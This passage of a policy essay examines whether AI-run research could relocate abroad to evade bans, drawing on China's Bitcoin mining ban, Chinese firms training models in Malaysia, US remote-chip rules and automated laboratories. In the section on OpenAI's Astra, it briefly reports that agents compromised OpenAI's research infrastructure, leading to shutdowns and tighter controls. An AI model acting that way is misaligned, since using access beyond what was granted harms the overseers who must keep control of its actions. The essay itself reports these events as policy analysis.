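A laboratory that needs only a few executives and some technicians is more like a business made up of machines than a university department. No country has banned AI-run research so far, but there are precedents for restricting work that depends mainly on computers. China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips from Chinese companies since 2022, and OpenAI restricted work on one of its own models in the summer of 2026.

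### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

In Bitcoin mining, computers around the world compete to guess a number that gives an acceptable result when run through a formula. The owner of the first computer to find one adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's ledger and earns new bitcoins. The hash rate is the number of guesses all the computers make per second. China had 75.5% of the hash rate in September 2019, according to *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). The Chinese government banned mining in June 2021.

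The ban reduced mining worldwide immediately, but only for about half a year. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports a low of 57.47 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second on June 27. The hash rate then more than tripled in under six months, to 193.64 on December 21, close to its level before the ban. It reached a record 248.11 in February 2022.

Estimates of the machines' locations come from mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their guesses and share the rewards. A pool can see the internet address each member connects from. The Cambridge centre's partner pools had about 37% of the world's hash rate when the centre first published their data in 2021. The table shows the shares the centre found. The American figure for September 2021 is from the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations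 despite ban last year*, which reported on the same data.

| Share of hash rate (%) | Sept 2019 | April 2021 | Aug 2021 | Sept 2021 | Jan 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5 | 46.0 | 0 | 22.3 | 21.1 |
| United States | 4.1 | 16.8 | 35.4 | 27.7 | 37.8 |
| Elsewhere | 20.4 | 37.2 | 64.6 | 50.0 | 41.1 |

China's share of mining had already fallen by almost 30 percentage points before the ban. It dropped to zero in July and August, then rebounded to 22% in September. The Cambridge centre doubts that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites within a month. It thinks many miners probably never stopped, but connected through foreign proxy servers until they felt safe using Chinese ones again.

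The figures allow a rough check of this explanation. The August shares imply a network of about 121 exahashes per second, all of it apparently outside China. In September the network had grown to about 137, but the part outside China had shrunk by about 15, to 106. Miners abroad are unlikely to have been switching machines off while the industry was recovering so fast. So about half of the 30 exahashes per second that reappeared in China had probably been running there in August under foreign addresses, and the proportion could be higher.

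More than half of China's earlier mining capacity was also apparently still running in China seven months after the government outlawed mining. If the network was as large in April 2021 as in January, China's 46% share was about 69 exahashes per second, compared with about 40 in January 2022. Miners used off-grid electricity and spread their machines over many small sites so that power companies wouldn't notice unusual consumption.

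The rest of the recovery took place abroad. American mining grew from 26 exahashes per second in June 2021 to 71 in January 2022, mostly in states with cheap power and spare space. Hash rates don't show whether a machine in Texas was new or came from Sichuan. The Bitcoin network pays out new coins at a nearly fixed rate, so when Chinese machines went offline, every other machine earned more, and foreign miners had a reason to expand even if nobody moved. The recovery probably included both Chinese miners relocating and foreign miners expanding to replace them.

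Some countries that seemed attractive could not keep the miners. Kazakhstan's share rose from 1.4% in September 2019 to 18.1% in August 2021, but power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown followed, and the government raised taxes on mining. Russia had plenty of energy and a border with China, but its mining capacity fell by about a third between August and January. The Cambridge centre suggests that Russia's central bank, which wanted to outlaw mining, may have scared companies off.

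### Why AI clusters are harder to move than mining machines

Chinese miners were used to moving. Every year many of them took their machines from Xinjiang, which has coal power, to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydroelectric power is cheap. Over the 2020 season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%, according to Rauchs.

This is possible because each mining machine works independently and needs electricity and a modest internet connection. A common model in 2021 weighed about 15 kilograms and could run in almost any ventilated warehouse with enough power. But the chips in a large AI training run have to exchange results constantly, so they need a fast network between them as well as a building that can power and cool them. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips weighs more than a tonne and uses liquid cooling.

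Power is another obstacle. The 43,000 chips the Californian developer would need for its training run would draw about 60 megawatts, if each used 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. A miner can divide that load among hundreds of small sites, but a developer that wants to train efficiently needs most of it in one place. The Institute for Progress calls grid connection a key constraint on building AI data centres even in the United States. A new data centre can also take more than a year to build. Another difference is that mining machines didn't need an American export licence.

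Agents that only read, plan and write code are easier to spread out. Two rented servers can run a first group, and more groups could work at other sites without a fast connection between the sites. Within AI-run research, running the agents therefore resembles mining most, and training their successors resembles it least.

AI chips are also easier than mining machines to put to other uses after a ban. The chips in a Bitcoin machine are useless for almost anything else. A Chinese owner could move the machine, hide it, sell it or leave it idle, and each idle machine lost about 170 yuan ($27) of profit a day, according to one estimate in the South China Morning Post. An AI chip that rents for $5.60 an hour loses $134 a day in rent when idle, but a developer that can't use it for banned research can use it for legal research or to serve customers.

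The owners didn't always have to move with their machines. One industry insider who spoke to the newspaper sold hosting for mining operations in Europe and the United States while the pandemic kept him in China.

### Training data carried to Malaysia

Companies can also move the work to chips in another country. In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model, according to Huang and Lin (2025), in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. American export controls kept such chips out of China, but a Chinese company could legally rent them from a foreign-owned data centre abroad, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware.

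Some later accounts of the trip give a much larger figure, 4.8 petabytes of data. This seems to come from multiplying 60 drives by 80 terabytes, but Huang and Lin give 80 terabytes as the total. That is about 1.3 terabytes per drive, an ordinary size. Drives holding 80 terabytes each would have had more than twice the capacity of the largest hard drives on sale at the time, which held about 36 terabytes. The error may also explain a TechRadar headline about "massive petabyte data transfers", which appears in the OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad*.

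The engineers flew because they expected that sending the data over the internet could take months. On the 10-gigabit line assumed earlier for the Californian developer, sending 80 terabytes would take about 18 hours. Sending it in two months would require only about 120 megabits per second, similar to a home broadband connection. A company's actual connection to another country can evidently be much worse than one it could lease in theory, though a developer in California would probably have better options than one in Beijing.

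Before the flight, the engineers spent more than eight weeks optimising the data and adjusting the training program, because they knew that major changes would be difficult once the data had left China. The company also needed an entity that the data centre would accept as a customer. In July 2024 it had rented servers there through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then began stricter checks on who was using their chips, and late that year the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian firm instead. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

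By mid-June the engineers had returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters. This was less than 1% as much data as they had taken out. The company and nearly all its people stayed in China, and only the computation took place in Malaysia.

If each server had eight chips, as is usual, the company had rented 2,400 chips. On the same assumptions about speed and price as before, those chips could do about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 60 days, less than a fifth of the estimated training compute of GPT-4, for about $19 million. A move on this scale is cheap for a frontier developer, but it would be too small for training a frontier model in 2026.

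Larger companies also used chips abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they used remotely. Chinese companies could also rent from data centres in the United States, but according to Carnegie, they probably preferred other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily within its own borders.

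The Malaysian case is good evidence that an AI company can send a training run abroad without relocating. It is weaker evidence that banned research could move the same way, because the Chinese government did not object to the work. The engineers could prepare openly at their own offices and bring the model home afterwards. If Congress banned a line of research, Californian engineers who did the same might face prosecution when they returned.

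Research is also harder to prepare in advance than a single training run. The engineers could spend eight weeks preparing because they already knew what they wanted to train. In research, the result of one experiment often determines the next, so somebody has to be able to change the plan as the work proceeds. Agents could help because a developer could run them on the foreign servers, next to the data, where they could rewrite the training program without waiting for an engineer in another country.

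### The American rule on remote use of chips

The United States was slow to respond. Chinese companies had been unable to import advanced chips directly since 2022, but no rule restricted their remote use of those chips until November 19, 2026, 17 months after Huang and Lin described the suitcases in the Wall Street Journal. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments.

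Under the main provision, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a "total processing performance" of 12 million. A chip's score on this measure is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. The chip assumed in the earlier estimates performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 15,840, and about 760 such chips reach the threshold.

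The 2,400 chips in Malaysia would have exceeded this limit about three times over. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, says the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. A company can't avoid the threshold simply by splitting its work among several sites, because the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to operate as one. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

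Chinese developers expect the rule to slow them down considerably. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the company cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026) adds that the next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until about the middle of 2027, and that the computing power available in China couldn't make up the shortfall.

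Anonymous sources gave these expectations a week after the rule took effect, and they concern a complete loss of access that hadn't happened. Chinese companies also faced another problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation of their models. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had already fallen behind schedule with a model of about three trillion parameters, partly because of these safeguards. One source told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that the chip rule could now delay the model's release from the end of 2026 to early 2027 or later.

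If progress is proportional to the square root of compute, as the earlier estimate assumed for human researchers, Moonshot would slow to half its speed, as it estimated, after losing about three quarters of its compute. With full automation, the same loss would slow progress by a factor of about 2.8, and the six months between releases would become 17. Release dates are a crude measure of research progress, but Moonshot's forecast suggests how much a developer can depend on chips that a foreign government controls.

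The companies looked for alternatives. Before the rule appeared, Moonshot was seeking Nvidia chips in Europe, according to Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. (Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.) Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* notes that it mainly wanted to run finished models there, though it also asked about training. Moving to Europe would help less now that the rule applies worldwide. Moonshot also reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and it planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. Z.AI released a smaller model, with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models about three to four times as large.

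The chips that Chinese companies had been renting stayed in Southeast Asia, and their owners started looking for other customers. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quotes the head of Liquid Compute, which tracks rental prices, as saying that data centres in the region are "trying to broker it into the US". The hourly price of a B300, an advanced Nvidia chip, fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. A drop this small suggests that owners expected little trouble replacing their Chinese tenants, at least at first.

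The restrictions may hurt planned data centres more than existing ones. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that lenders had delayed or were reviewing four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion, but had not cancelled any. In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), a former manager of a Malaysian project said that up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Some operators had reserved large amounts of electricity, half of it for Chinese clients.

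The Malaysian government's position also changed. In June 2025, after the report about the suitcases, its trade ministry said that Malaysian law did not treat servers with Nvidia chips as controlled goods and that data centres were "free to make their own commercial decisions", according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). On November 24, 2026, the United States blacklisted a Singapore company, Megaspeed, and six related firms over the suspected diversion of chips. The ministry then had data centres warned not to host or serve any of the seven. Malaysia had economic reasons to cooperate. American companies accounted for about RM60 billion of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, compared with RM38 billion from China.

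A developer leaving California could not count on such a country to protect it, although the rule as written would not stop it from renting chips abroad. The remote-use provision applies to customers headquartered in China and other countries under an American arms embargo, so a developer that moved its headquarters to London would not be covered. To stop the company, the government would need a new rule or an order aimed at it. The earlier delay suggests the company might have months or years to work before the government acted. But Chinese companies renting abroad were one of many problems for American officials, while a frontier developer that openly left to escape a ban would get their attention immediately.

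### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

The closest example to AI-run research comes from inside a single company. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that its researchers used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a method that has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever earned a high score, on its newest models for two weeks. Computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new environment.

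On August 7, OpenAI added a narrower restriction. Researchers could run Astra, one of its new models, only in higher-security environments, because preliminary evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. During the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

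These percentages are enough to work out how the chips were divided. Let *A* be the computing power for Astra-class models before August 7, and *B* the amount for all other models. Then:

0.172 × *B* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*, so *B* ≈ 2.9 × *A*

Astra-class models therefore accounted for about a quarter of the total before the restriction and about a tenth a week later. The total fell by only about 2%. Within a week, nearly all the chips were being used for other work, and none had been moved.

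This is displacement inside one firm. It resembles what may have happened in stem cell research, where some American laboratories probably switched from human embryonic cells to adult or animal cells. A biologist who switches has to learn new techniques and perhaps apply for a new grant. A researcher at OpenAI could use the same chips for a different job, and agents can start on it as soon as somebody describes it.

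The figures cover only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, and they measure how many chips were in use, not how valuable the results were. Researchers may have filled the gap with experiments they had previously thought not worth running. OpenAI had also imposed the restriction on itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* remarks that the data show what a safety restriction achieves in a company that wanted it to work. A company that opposed a restriction might spend the same week looking for a way around it.

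The difference between July and August matters for how a government might design a ban. When OpenAI restricted a service that much of its training depended on, total use fell. When it restricted one class of models, researchers used the chips for other models. A ban on a narrow kind of research, such as using agents to build their own successors, would leave the Californian developer with plenty of legal uses for its chips, so it would be under less financial pressure to take the work abroad. The pause on all advanced development that Sanders proposed would leave far fewer legal uses, apart from running existing models for customers.

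## Research that needs physical experiments

Bitcoin mining and model training take place entirely on computers, but much research also needs things that can't be sent over a network, such as tissue samples, mice or patients. How easily AI-run research could leave a country therefore depends on the field, especially on what it takes to test an idea. The table runs from research that needs only a computer to research that needs patients.

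| Kind of research | How researchers test an idea | What they need at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A program checks the proof | A modest number of servers |
| Small computational studies | They run code and compare results | A modest number of servers, and data |
| Training frontier models | They train a large model and measure it | Tens of thousands of chips, power, a fast network |
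| Routine chemistry and protein work | Robots or technicians mix and measure samples | Instruments, reagents, technicians |
| Cell and animal studies | They grow cells or observe animals | Laboratories, animal housing, skilled staff, permits |
| Clinical trials | They treat patients and follow them up | Hospitals, doctors, patients, ethical approval |

A company could equip a protein laboratory abroad for far less than 43,000 AI chips would cost, so this ranking is not by cost. No government monitors the trade in incubators as closely as the trade in AI chips.

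### Mathematics and small computational studies

In August 2026, agents running Anthropic's Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is greater than two. The agents formalised Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof by rewriting it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of agents took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told them what to prove first. The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

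The agents produced about six billion tokens, or 6,300 a second. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that an eight-chip server running DeepSeek's model could generate about 14,800 tokens a second under heavy load, so the writing alone might have needed only one or two servers. The agents also had to read a lot, and Anthropic's model may take more computing power to run. But even 100 such servers would contain 800 chips, less than 2% of the number the Californian developer would need for its training run. Compiling the finished proof from scratch takes just under six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores.

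In a smaller project, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days. Someone could do the same without the model weights from any country where Anthropic sells subscriptions, unless the American government cut off foreign users, as it did in June.

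Formalising a known proof suits agents because Lean immediately checks whether each step is valid. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician with a five-year grant for similar work thinks we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result. But Anthropic contrasts the Fermat project with the AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics.

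Some computational research is nearly as easy to move. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) gives the example of Sakana AI's AI Scientist, which turns a machine learning idea into a draft paper, doing the coding, experiments and analysis entirely in software. Larger simulations need more hardware, and training frontier models needs so much that chips become the main obstacle to relocating.

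### When testing is the slow part

An agent that predicts what a protein does has to wait for somebody to make the protein and test it. Experiments use up samples and occupy instruments, and *Scaling Science* (2026) also lists reaction and cell culture times as a hard limit. More agents can't shorten those times. If a project spends one week planning and three weeks growing cells, agents that planned instantly would reduce each cycle from four weeks to three.

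Clinical trials also have to find patients. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could speed up recruitment by searching health records for people who qualify. Those people still have to agree to take part and be able to reach a hospital running the trial.

A survey suggests testing is already holding back some AI-assisted research. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Those who reported a net time saving from AI put it at just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. 44% said their main bottleneck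 had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years.

The later stages of research don't always happen in a laboratory. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that physical experiments or data collection held back nearly a quarter of respondents, and about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. Checking AI output also takes time. Among scientists who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved on checking.

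Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the sample may include too many frequent AI users, because the researchers recruited it through online panels. Codreanu told Gamble that the survey did not assess the quality of the untested hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. If most were poor, a longer list would matter little. The survey is reasonable evidence that many laboratories are producing hypotheses faster than they test them, but it can't show how many discoveries are being delayed by a lack of available instruments.

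In a field with such a backlog, moving agents abroad would accomplish little unless the new country had spare laboratory capacity. Otherwise, the agents would add ideas to a list that local scientists were already struggling to get through.

### How a self-driving laboratory works

A self-driving laboratory tries to speed up testing by using software to design experiments and robots to carry them out. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5, then one of OpenAI's leading models, directed Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the work in detail in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

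The aim was to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses machinery extracted from cells instead of growing living ones. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the yield by its brightness. Each cycle went as follows:

1. GPT-5 designed recipes for a plastic plate with 384 tiny wells. A plate tested 78 recipes, with four copies of each, alongside controls.
2. Software rejected designs that the laboratory couldn't carry out, such as those that used an ingredient it didn't stock.
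3. Another program turned the accepted designs into instructions for the robots.
4. Robotic arms and a track moved each plate between instruments that added the liquids, kept the mixture warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow.
5. The results went back to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote notes and designed the next plates.

The first round relied only on what GPT-5 had learned in training. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 recipes on 480 plates. The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 that another team had reported in 2025, and its yield was 27% higher. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design errors. In one, a unit conversion mistake left only two sugars in every well.

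The cost figure comes from tests that people ran by hand in small tubes, not from the robots' plates. The same recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the plates, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture there.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when the model gained access to the internet, data analysis tools and the other team's paper. Ginkgo's staff had also just improved the cell extract and changed the DNA. Smith and colleagues compared their results with the other team's published figures, so some of the saving could come from better ingredients. When they used one of the recipes to make 12 other proteins, only six were produced at levels visible in a standard laboratory test.

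### The people and supplies that remain

The robots did most of the repetitive work, but people still prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded the machines. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' protocols, grew the bacteria for the cell extract and froze the extract at −80°C. An outside company produced the DNA in bulk. After criticism in GPT-5's notes of the large differences between copies of the same recipe, staff changed the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that laboratory work still needs experienced operators.

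A company could hire many of these people in any country with a biotechnology industry, so it might not have to persuade its own scientists to emigrate. The company would depend more on local suppliers. Smith and colleagues report that materials, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in such laboratories. GPT-5 also suggested several enzymes that might have lowered the cost of the protein, but most were not for sale, so the team left them out.

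Even with automation, the research was slower than computing. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, although a plate usually spent only 20 hours incubating. At busy times, plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours because Ginkgo's machines were also running other projects.

Most biology is harder to automate than mixing liquids in a plate. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that robots are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. Even when robots do the work, a person usually still decides whether a proposed experiment is feasible and informative, according to *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026).

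*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) found no verified case, as of July 2026, of an agent making a new discovery and confirming it by physical experiment without human help. Investors expect this to change. Lila Sciences has raised about $500 million to build robotic laboratories, and Periodic Labs raised $300 million for automated materials research.

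### Ordering an experiment from another country

Customers operate Ginkgo's cloud laboratory remotely through software. GPT-5 exchanged only files with the machines in Boston, and it could have exchanged the same files with machines in Singapore. An American company could therefore keep its agents and scientists at home and order an experiment abroad. If the work needed a particular piece of DNA, the company could send the sequence and have a local supplier make it. Patient samples and live animals would still have to cross the border or come from the host country.

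Companies were commissioning physical experiments abroad long before AI agents could design them. Drug companies, for example, run many early clinical trials in Australia, where an ethics committee can approve most of them without a full scientific review by the national regulator. The patients and doctors are Australian, and the company's researchers can stay where they are.

A remote experiment is often subject to the rules of both the host country and the customer's country, depending on what each regulates. The host country controls what happens in the laboratory. In the United States, for instance, a laboratory must register with the federal government before it can keep anthrax bacteria, wherever the customer is.

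The customer's government can regulate the person who orders the experiment. Under Germany's Stem Cell Act of 2002, scientists in Germany risked prosecution if they helped with research abroad on cell lines that the act did not allow. In 2008, parliament limited the penalties to work inside Germany. A government can also withhold money. In May 2025, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (work that makes pathogens more harmful or contagious) in countries such as China and Iran.

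A remote laboratory is most useful for avoiding a law that forbids an experiment only within a company's home country. If the law also forbids people in that country to commission the experiment elsewhere, the company would need someone abroad to place the order. That ban would be difficult to enforce because a file of recipes looks much like any other business data. The laboratory's operator is easier to regulate, since it knows what it is mixing and may have a licence that regulators could revoke. But Ferreira da Silva and colleagues warn that existing policy does not address the risk that people will use capable models and remote laboratories to do harm.

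A company could also move only its AI agents abroad. Suppose a country allowed experiments on a virus but banned AI agents from designing them. The company could keep its laboratory and biologists there, run the agents on rented servers in another country and have them send back the designs. Moving the agents might take minutes. To prevent this, the government would have to make the laboratory disclose who or what had designed each experiment.

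## Whether the historical comparison still holds

A developer can move agents abroad in minutes, whereas a biologist who designs experiments has to decide to emigrate. This difference is the basis of a challenge to the usual reply about research flight:

1. Past restrictions on research caused little flight.
2. The reason was that scientists would not emigrate.
3. AI-run research does not need scientists to emigrate.
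4. The past therefore understates how much AI-run research would leave.

The conclusion follows only if research stayed in its home country mainly because scientists were reluctant to emigrate, and if nothing else would keep AI-run research there.

### How much research past restrictions drove away

The claim of little flight is well supported for scientists, since few American stem cell scientists emigrated after 2001. It is weaker for their work, because derivation of stem cell lines grew in Britain and China, and foreign partners did some of the restricted experiments for American laboratories. China's ban on Bitcoin mining is a clearer exception, because mining abroad replaced most of the lost capacity within months.

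*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* gives examples from other fields. American regulators gradually made new nuclear power plants uneconomical after the 1970s. Their rules applied only in the United States, but nuclear research seems to have slowed worldwide, and countries that build plants today still use pre-1970 designs. During the pandemic, Russia and China relaxed some of their rules on vaccine development and approved vaccines before Western countries did. Those vaccines were less effective, which the essay attributes to the best medical research being concentrated in the West.

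These examples suggest that permission alone does not attract research. But the essay mostly discusses technologies whose development stopped or slowed, so it can't show how often a restriction drives work abroad.

### Other reasons the research stayed

Reluctance to emigrate can explain why scientists stayed only if staying hindered their work. For many American stem cell scientists it did so only slightly, because the restriction was mild. The Bush policy was even the first to let federal grants reach the field. Furman and colleagues point out that the Clinton administration had invited proposals but never made a grant. By 2005 the federal government was spending about $24 million a year on human embryonic stem cell research. If scientists stayed because the restriction was mild, we can learn little from their behaviour about the effect of a ban, which would force any laboratory to leave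 or stop, whether people or agents did the work.

Scientists could also find other funding at home. Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding roughly matched federal funding in the years after the policy, and Cornell, Stanford and several other institutions each received pledges of more than $10 million. Frontier AI developers already rely on private money, so this explanation implies that a limit on public funding would drive almost nobody away, but private money would not help if the research itself were illegal.

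If American stem cell scientists stayed because collaborators abroad could do the restricted experiments, AI-run research might move abroad more easily, while the people running it might move even less. Stem cell scientists needed collaborators who could keep the cells alive, and few laboratories had that skill. An AI developer only needs to rent servers abroad and run its own agents on them.

*Muddling along* offers another explanation. Most innovation in an industry comes from one or a few cities, and when regulation crushes such a cluster, it typically does not re-form in another country. For example, the research community at Bell Labs, which had invented the transistor, fragmented after antitrust law broke up its owner, the American telephone monopoly, in 1982. On this account, a strict American ban would destroy more AI research than it moved. That outcome is less likely for AI because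 China and Britain already have strong laboratories, and *Muddling along* concedes that AI research is easier to do remotely than work on other emerging technologies.

Reluctance to move probably still played a part. Stem cell scientists outside the leading universities had less access to donors, and their output recovered only partly, yet there is no sign that they left in large numbers. Some of them could switch to adult or animal cells, so even they rarely had to choose between emigrating and giving up. German scientists had fewer ways to continue at home, so a study of how many emigrated after the 2002 law would better test how strong the reluctance is.

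### Needing fewer people and needing none

Only a laboratory with no scientists can completely ignore scientists' reluctance to move, and no frontier developer had such a laboratory in 2026. In August, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development but did none of it fully autonomously. However, according to the Institute for Progress, the letter that more than 1,300 employees signed in July implies that frontier companies are close to full automation.

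Until then, a smaller staff reduces the obstacle but doesn't remove it. Persuading 84 people to move abroad is easier than persuading 840. But if only six of the 84 can choose good experiments, those six can prevent the laboratory from moving by refusing to go.

Full automation would make researchers' reluctance to move irrelevant, but the laboratory would still have owners and executives. *Muddling along* notes that a government can enforce its law based on where people live as well as where the research takes place. The United States also pursues people abroad. Federal prosecutors tried Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in an American court even though he had moved himself and his business to the Bahamas. The Californian developer's executives might therefore have to emigrate and risk extradition to run a foreign laboratory, even if it employed no researchers.

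### Staff and chips together

Even a laboratory with no reluctant staff needs chips. Let *s* be the share of the necessary people that a laboratory can get abroad, and *c* the share of the necessary chips. If neither can replace the other, the laboratory's capacity abroad, as a share of its capacity at home, is the smaller of the two:

min(*s*, *c*)

Suppose a human-staffed lab can persuade 20% of its researchers to move, while an AI-run lab can bring all of the few people it still needs. Each lab uses a million chips at home. Abroad, each can rent either 43,000 chips, the earlier figure for one large training run, or as many as it wants.

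| Laboratory | Staff abroad (*s*) | Chips abroad (*c*) | Capacity abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-staffed, 43,000 chips | 20% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| AI-run, 43,000 chips | 100% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Human-staffed, unlimited chips | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| AI-run, unlimited chips | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Replacing researchers with agents helps only if the laboratory can get more than 200,000 chips abroad, because below that number chips are scarcer than people. It makes no difference with 43,000 chips, but would raise capacity fivefold if chips were unlimited. A government order blocking the move would add a third term to the formula, equal to zero, which no supply of staff or chips could offset.

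In practice, people and chips can probably replace each other to some extent. The earlier formula for a laboratory that loses chips allows for this. Applied to the loss of researchers as well, it implies that the human-staffed laboratory with 43,000 chips would keep about 14% of its former pace:

0.2<sup>0.25</sup> × 0.043<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 0.14

The AI-run laboratory would keep only about 9% of its speed, the tenfold slowdown calculated earlier. It might still do more research in total, since agents would have made it faster to begin with.

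Chips are probably a harder obstacle than staff to relocating frontier model training, so it matters little whether scientists would emigrate. Formal mathematics needs so few chips that staff are the harder obstacle, and agents could make that research much easier to relocate.

### When a company decides

Stem cell scientists each had to decide whether to emigrate. If 1,000 scientists each had a 10% chance of leaving and decided independently, about 100 would leave, give or take 20, and a country's past losses would predict its future losses well.

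A few companies do most frontier AI research. If five companies each did a fifth of it and each had an independent 10% chance of leaving after a restriction, the average loss would be 10% of the research. But there would be a 59% chance that no company left, and any departure would take at least a fifth of the research. A history without departures is therefore weak evidence that the next restriction will cause none.

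Managers who move AI research abroad also have different things to lose than scientists who emigrate. An executive can send model weights to a foreign data centre without giving up colleagues, a house or a partner's job.

However, a single government order can stop a company that has decided to move. Manus, a start-up founded in Beijing that makes an AI agent, announced in July 2025 that it had moved its office to Singapore. The move may have helped Manus get American investment and advanced chips, which American rules largely deny to Chinese AI companies (Gordon, 2026, *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal shows how far*). That December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion, and that the start-up would close its operations in China.

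In March 2026, Chinese officials summoned Manus's co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing, questioned them about possible violations of investment rules, and told them they could not leave the country, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). On April 27, China's economic planning agency ordered the companies to undo the sale. Meta had already begun absorbing Manus's team of about 100 people, and a source quoted in eWeek's *Manus Founders Blocked From Leaving China Over $2B Meta Acquisition* had predicted that undoing the deal would be "messy". Meta did not contest the order, and in August Manus told users that it would soon be independent again (Stanciuc, 2026, *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*).

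The order reversed Manus's sale but not its move to Singapore, so the case is only a partial precedent for making a company move back. The exit ban also worked because both founders had travelled to Beijing. But the case shows that a government can still control a company months after it has moved its office abroad, if the company's leaders visit the country it left.

### Keeping a small staff at home

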